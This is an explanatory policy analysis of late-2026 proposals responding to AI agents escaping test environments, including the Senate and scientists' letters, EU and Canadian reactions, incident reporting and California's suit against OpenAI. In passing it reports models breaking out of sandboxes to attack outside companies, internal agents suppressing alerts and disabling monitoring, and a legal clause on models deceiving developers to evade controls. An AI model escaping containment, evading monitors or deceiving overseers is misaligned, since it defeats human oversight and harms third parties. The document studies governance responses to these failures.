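Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published the September letter to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Minority Leader Chuck Schumer. Twenty organisations signed, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The five individual signatories included Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly.

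They wanted any federal law on advanced AI to meet these conditions:

- The government, not the companies, sets mandatory and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent auditors examine both the models and the way companies develop them, whether or not the companies agree.
- Congress sets a floor, meaning a minimum level of protection, and states remain free to add stricter rules.

The Illinois law of July 2026 requires auditors to check each company against its own safety framework. Under the Senate letter's proposal, auditors could apply a standard that the companies had not written themselves. But the signatories did not say what the standard should contain or which agency should write it. It is easy to check whether a bill gives an agency the power to set the standard, but the agency could still adopt a very weak one.

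The signatories also wrote that advanced AI clearly poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The summer's break-ins are good evidence that developers' controls had failed, but much weaker evidence of a threat to humanity's existence. The case for audits doesn't depend on such a threat.

Outsiders can check conduct against a standard only if it is public. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked President Trump to publish the confidential, voluntary framework under which his administration reviews frontier models before wider release. The signatories included the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, which usually take opposite sides. The groups warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

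### Congress before and after the letter

Senators were already considering binding rules. Two days before the letter, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on a bill that Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. Under the bill, developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court.

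The signatories therefore can't take credit for the idea of binding federal rules. They had more to gain on the other two points, because the senators' draft would have overridden state AI laws and the negotiators were still arguing over who should run safety tests. But there was no published text when Stan wrote, and in November Congress was still considering several competing proposals.

In the House of Representatives, Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act brought the bill closer to the letter. She and Jay Obernolte introduced the original version on 23 July, and it covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the original would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.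 Trahan published a summary of her rewrite on 19 November. The new version would override only weaker state laws.

Trahan made this change two months after the letter, and it matches what the signatories wanted. But they had written to the Senate, and Trahan had stronger reasons of her own. The Democrats' election victory sixteen days earlier had reduced her need for Republican votes in the next Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. A safety group had also criticised the pair's draft as too weak in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from another bill.

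Opponents of a floor want one set of rules for the whole country. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law will help consumers and industry only if it replaces state rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, made a similar case in a debate on 1 December, described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He pointed out that some states require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they would need to do so.

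That is a real problem for consumer companies, but it has little to do with audits of frontier models. At the same debate Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objected to blocking state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler, a privacy advocate, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. A federal minimum that high would give states less reason to add their own rules, and companies would get most of the consistency they want.

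Anthropic has drafted a bill too. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer, a requirement similar to the mandatory audits in the Senate letter. But the bill would override some state laws, and the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The ideas come from a framework Anthropic published in June, so the Senate letter cannot have prompted them.

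Schumer, one of the letter's two addressees, will lead the Senate majority from January. This improves the signatories' prospects, but President Trump opposes binding regulation and can veto a bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects Democrats to press for rules on frontier models but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

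### The scientists' letter

The Senate letter left the technical content of safety standards to government. Four weeks later, researchers in AI and computer security proposed some of that content in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They wrote that the break-ins could be seen both as evidence that developers need to make models more predictable and as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". They wanted developers to deal with both problems, and made three recommendations.

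1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models should immediately adopt containment systems that give a high degree of assurance. At first they should air-gap these models by default, which means disconnecting them from the internet.
2. An international body should standardise safe ways to give models more access than an air gap allows. It should also record and track containment failures.
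3. Organisations must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, which should eventually make them public.

David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said he and his colleagues drafted the text after talking to people in AI research and computer security (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The signatories from AI research included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Thomas Dietterich, who had helped to write the Future of Life Institute's first letter in 2015. Those from computer security included Dan Boneh of Stanford, David Basin of ETH Zurich and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon. Security researchers know how sandboxes fail, so their endorsement is more informative here than it would be on a prediction about superintelligence.

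The list had 420 signatories at an early count. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* gave 463 from 34 countries, and Infocom reported 499 by 19 October. The later signatures show that more academics agreed once they had seen the text, but add little to the evidence provided by the experts on the first list.

Some news reports made the letter sound harsher than it was. elDiarioAR's *Más de 400 científicos denuncian la “negligencia” de los laboratorios de IA* presented it as an accusation of negligence, although the scientists offered negligence as one of two ways to see the incidents. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported that the scientists considered voluntary industry commitments insufficient. The published text does not discuss voluntary commitments, though it says organisations "must" report failures.

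Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. This is a weak objection to the letter, because better containment is an engineering solution. Anyone who thinks a model escaped only because someone configured a test badly has good reason to want tests disconnected from the internet. LeCun's view is a stronger objection to the Senate letter, whose signatories did present the incidents as a sign of existential danger.

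### What air-gapping would cost

Air-gapping is a standard an inspector can check, because a computer either has an outside connection or does not. But the scientists did not define a cyber-capable model. Most advanced models can write software and find at least some flaws in it, so a broad definition could cover nearly every frontier model. A narrow definition would need a test and a threshold, which the letter does not include.

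Some tests would be fairly easy to disconnect from the internet. OpenAI's agents were working on an evaluation that contains 898 real software flaws, according to Infocom, and testers can copy flawed software onto an isolated machine. They would need time to prepare everything the model might legitimately need, such as manuals and programming tools. Anthropic's experience suggests that a real air gap would also prevent some accidents. Its models reached outside companies because a testing partner had mistakenly left an environment connected to the internet.

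Tests of what a model does online are harder to disconnect from the internet. A developer that wants to know whether an agent can safely book travel or research a topic can build imitation websites, but the agent might behave differently on real ones. Disconnecting tests would also make work harder for outside testers, who often use a model over the internet and would instead have to visit the developer or use isolated equipment. This is possible, since METR's researchers already have office space at Anthropic, but it would be difficult for a small university group.

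The default would be most disruptive for models that companies have already released. The scientists' recommendation covers organisations "deploying" models, and a model without an internet connection can't serve customers online. Taken literally, the default would therefore shut down an ordinary online service until the new body had approved a safer way to run it. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* described the request as applying during testing, which is more practical but narrower than the recommendation's wording.

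Disconnecting released models could also leave defenders worse off. On 27 August, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and more than 100 other signatories published their own open letter, described in The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). They wanted AI companies to give their best models to hospitals and infrastructure providers so that these organisations could prepare for attacks. A hospital could use a disconnected model to examine copies of its software, but could not easily use it to watch its network for intruders. The companies would benefit commercially from wide use of their products, but the need for defence is real.

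An air gap around tests would not protect against every failure, either. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such agents need access to some of the company's systems to do their jobs. The scientists wrote that what a connected model is allowed to do should depend on how well people can predict its behaviour. Their proposed body would have to turn that principle into rules, which is much harder than requiring developers to disconnect a machine.

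### Replies from Brussels and Ottawa

The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, gave an interview to Foo on 9 October, four days before the letter appeared. In *La responsable européenne des technologies estime que l'Union est «bien armée»*, she says that the AI Act is fully sufficient to deal with rogue agents and covers a model's whole life cycle. Her comments were about the incidents and were not a rejection of the scientists' proposals.

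The Commission started asking companies about safety in late August, well before either letter, so neither could have caused this work. Virkkunen explains in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that it sent questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, along with guidance on how outsiders should evaluate them. Such questions can lead to formal investigations and fines.

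It is less clear that the Act is sufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the incidents raised questions about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. The Act mainly regulates models that companies have put on the European market. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a developer's duties begin only at release, the Act would miss much of what worries the scientists. Virkkunen's statement about the whole life cycle suggests that the Commission will argue that these duties begin before release.

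Canada was already promoting a similar international body. CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a global "technology stability" body in mid-September. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed it with other G7 ministers on 22 September, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Solomon wanted the body to evaluate models before release, and his plan also included a way to report incidents, according to Nichols.

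The Canadian plan came before the scientists' October letter, so the letter did not give the government the idea. Some of the scientists may have influenced the plan privately, since the government funds and consults them and can learn their views without an open letter. Gillian Hadfield, who signed the letter, had recently joined Carney's AI advisory council, and two other signatories lead the research programme at the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Bengio's non-profit was also due to share an investment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany.

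On 3 December Solomon called the board "more urgent" but did not confirm that governments would create it, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Days earlier, an apparent attack on Canadian government systems had affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, which explains his urgency better than a letter from October does. The model for the plan is the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. A similar body could collect reports and publish standards, but countries would have to decide whether to make developers follow them.

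Who sits on such a body will also matter. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, warned in September against letting a few Silicon Valley companies set the rules and shut out competitors. The scientists' plan to consult governments and a wide range of experts partly addresses this concern.

### Who hears about a failure

Developers already have some duties to report incidents, but the reports go to separate authorities and the public sees little of them.

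| Rule or proposal | What is reportable | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish reports |
| California's SB 53, in force | Critical safety incidents | The state's emergency services office | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
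| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Major safety incidents | The Commerce Department | Unknown, because the draft is private |
| Scientists' letter | Security incidents involving a containment failure | A new international body | Eventually |

How an incident is defined matters as much as who receives the report. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face met neither condition. The scientists' category would include it without anyone having to show how dangerous it was, just as an aviation authority can learn from a near miss in which nobody was hurt.

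Publication is also risky, because an attacker could use a detailed report to repeat the break-in. The word "eventually" allows time to fix the flaw first, but the scientists set no deadline, so a body under pressure from companies could delay publication for years. They also did not say who would punish a developer that reported nothing. If the victims had not noticed the break-in either, the new body might never know that a report was missing.

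American lawmakers may strengthen incident reporting before any international body exists. Lau and colleagues write that Trahan's revised bill would expand safety incident reporting, and that Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose such incidents. Fiefia intends to reintroduce a Utah bill that would require incident reports. The scientists' letter need not have prompted these efforts, since the summer's events had already shown how much depended on voluntary disclosure.

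### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court, using existing law to try to force changes in testing. He alleges that the company misled the public about the safety of its work and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a community. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes his claim that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

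OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. The break-ins at Anthropic, Google and Meta support his point that the problem is common, but other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI took reasonable care.

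Bonta wants the court to order secure testing environments and monitoring systems. If he wins, OpenAI would have to meet a binding version of the containment request, though a judge might not require an air gap. The financial penalty could be small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so if the court counted each of the 80 reported incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from unlawful conduct, which could cost it far more. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

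Bonta filed the suit after both letters, but the inquiry behind it began earlier. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, had described his investigation by 6 September. Other states had acted by early August, when 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The break-in is enough to explain these actions without either letter.

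### Letters with the same cause as the policies

The Hugging Face break-in, rather than the scientists' letter, also explains developers' changes to testing. In August OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The company had responded to the attack by promising "more isolated" test environments and better controls on agents. That promise resembles the scientists' first recommendation but is vaguer than an air gap. After its own agents attacked another company, OpenAI had little need for a letter from 420 academics to know that its sandbox was inadequate.

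The break-ins prompted the letters, the lawsuits, the official questions and the new bills, so the letters' own effect can be found only in details that the incidents alone would not have suggested. A regulator that wanted safer tests could choose stronger sandboxes, more monitoring or licences. It would have less reason to choose disconnection by default, with exceptions only under an internationally agreed standard, unless it had read the scientists' proposal or talked to them. The same is true of a shared register of containment failures that becomes public after a delay.

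As of early December 2026, no government was known to have adopted either arrangement. Only a few weeks had passed, and standards bodies take much longer than that to write a standard.
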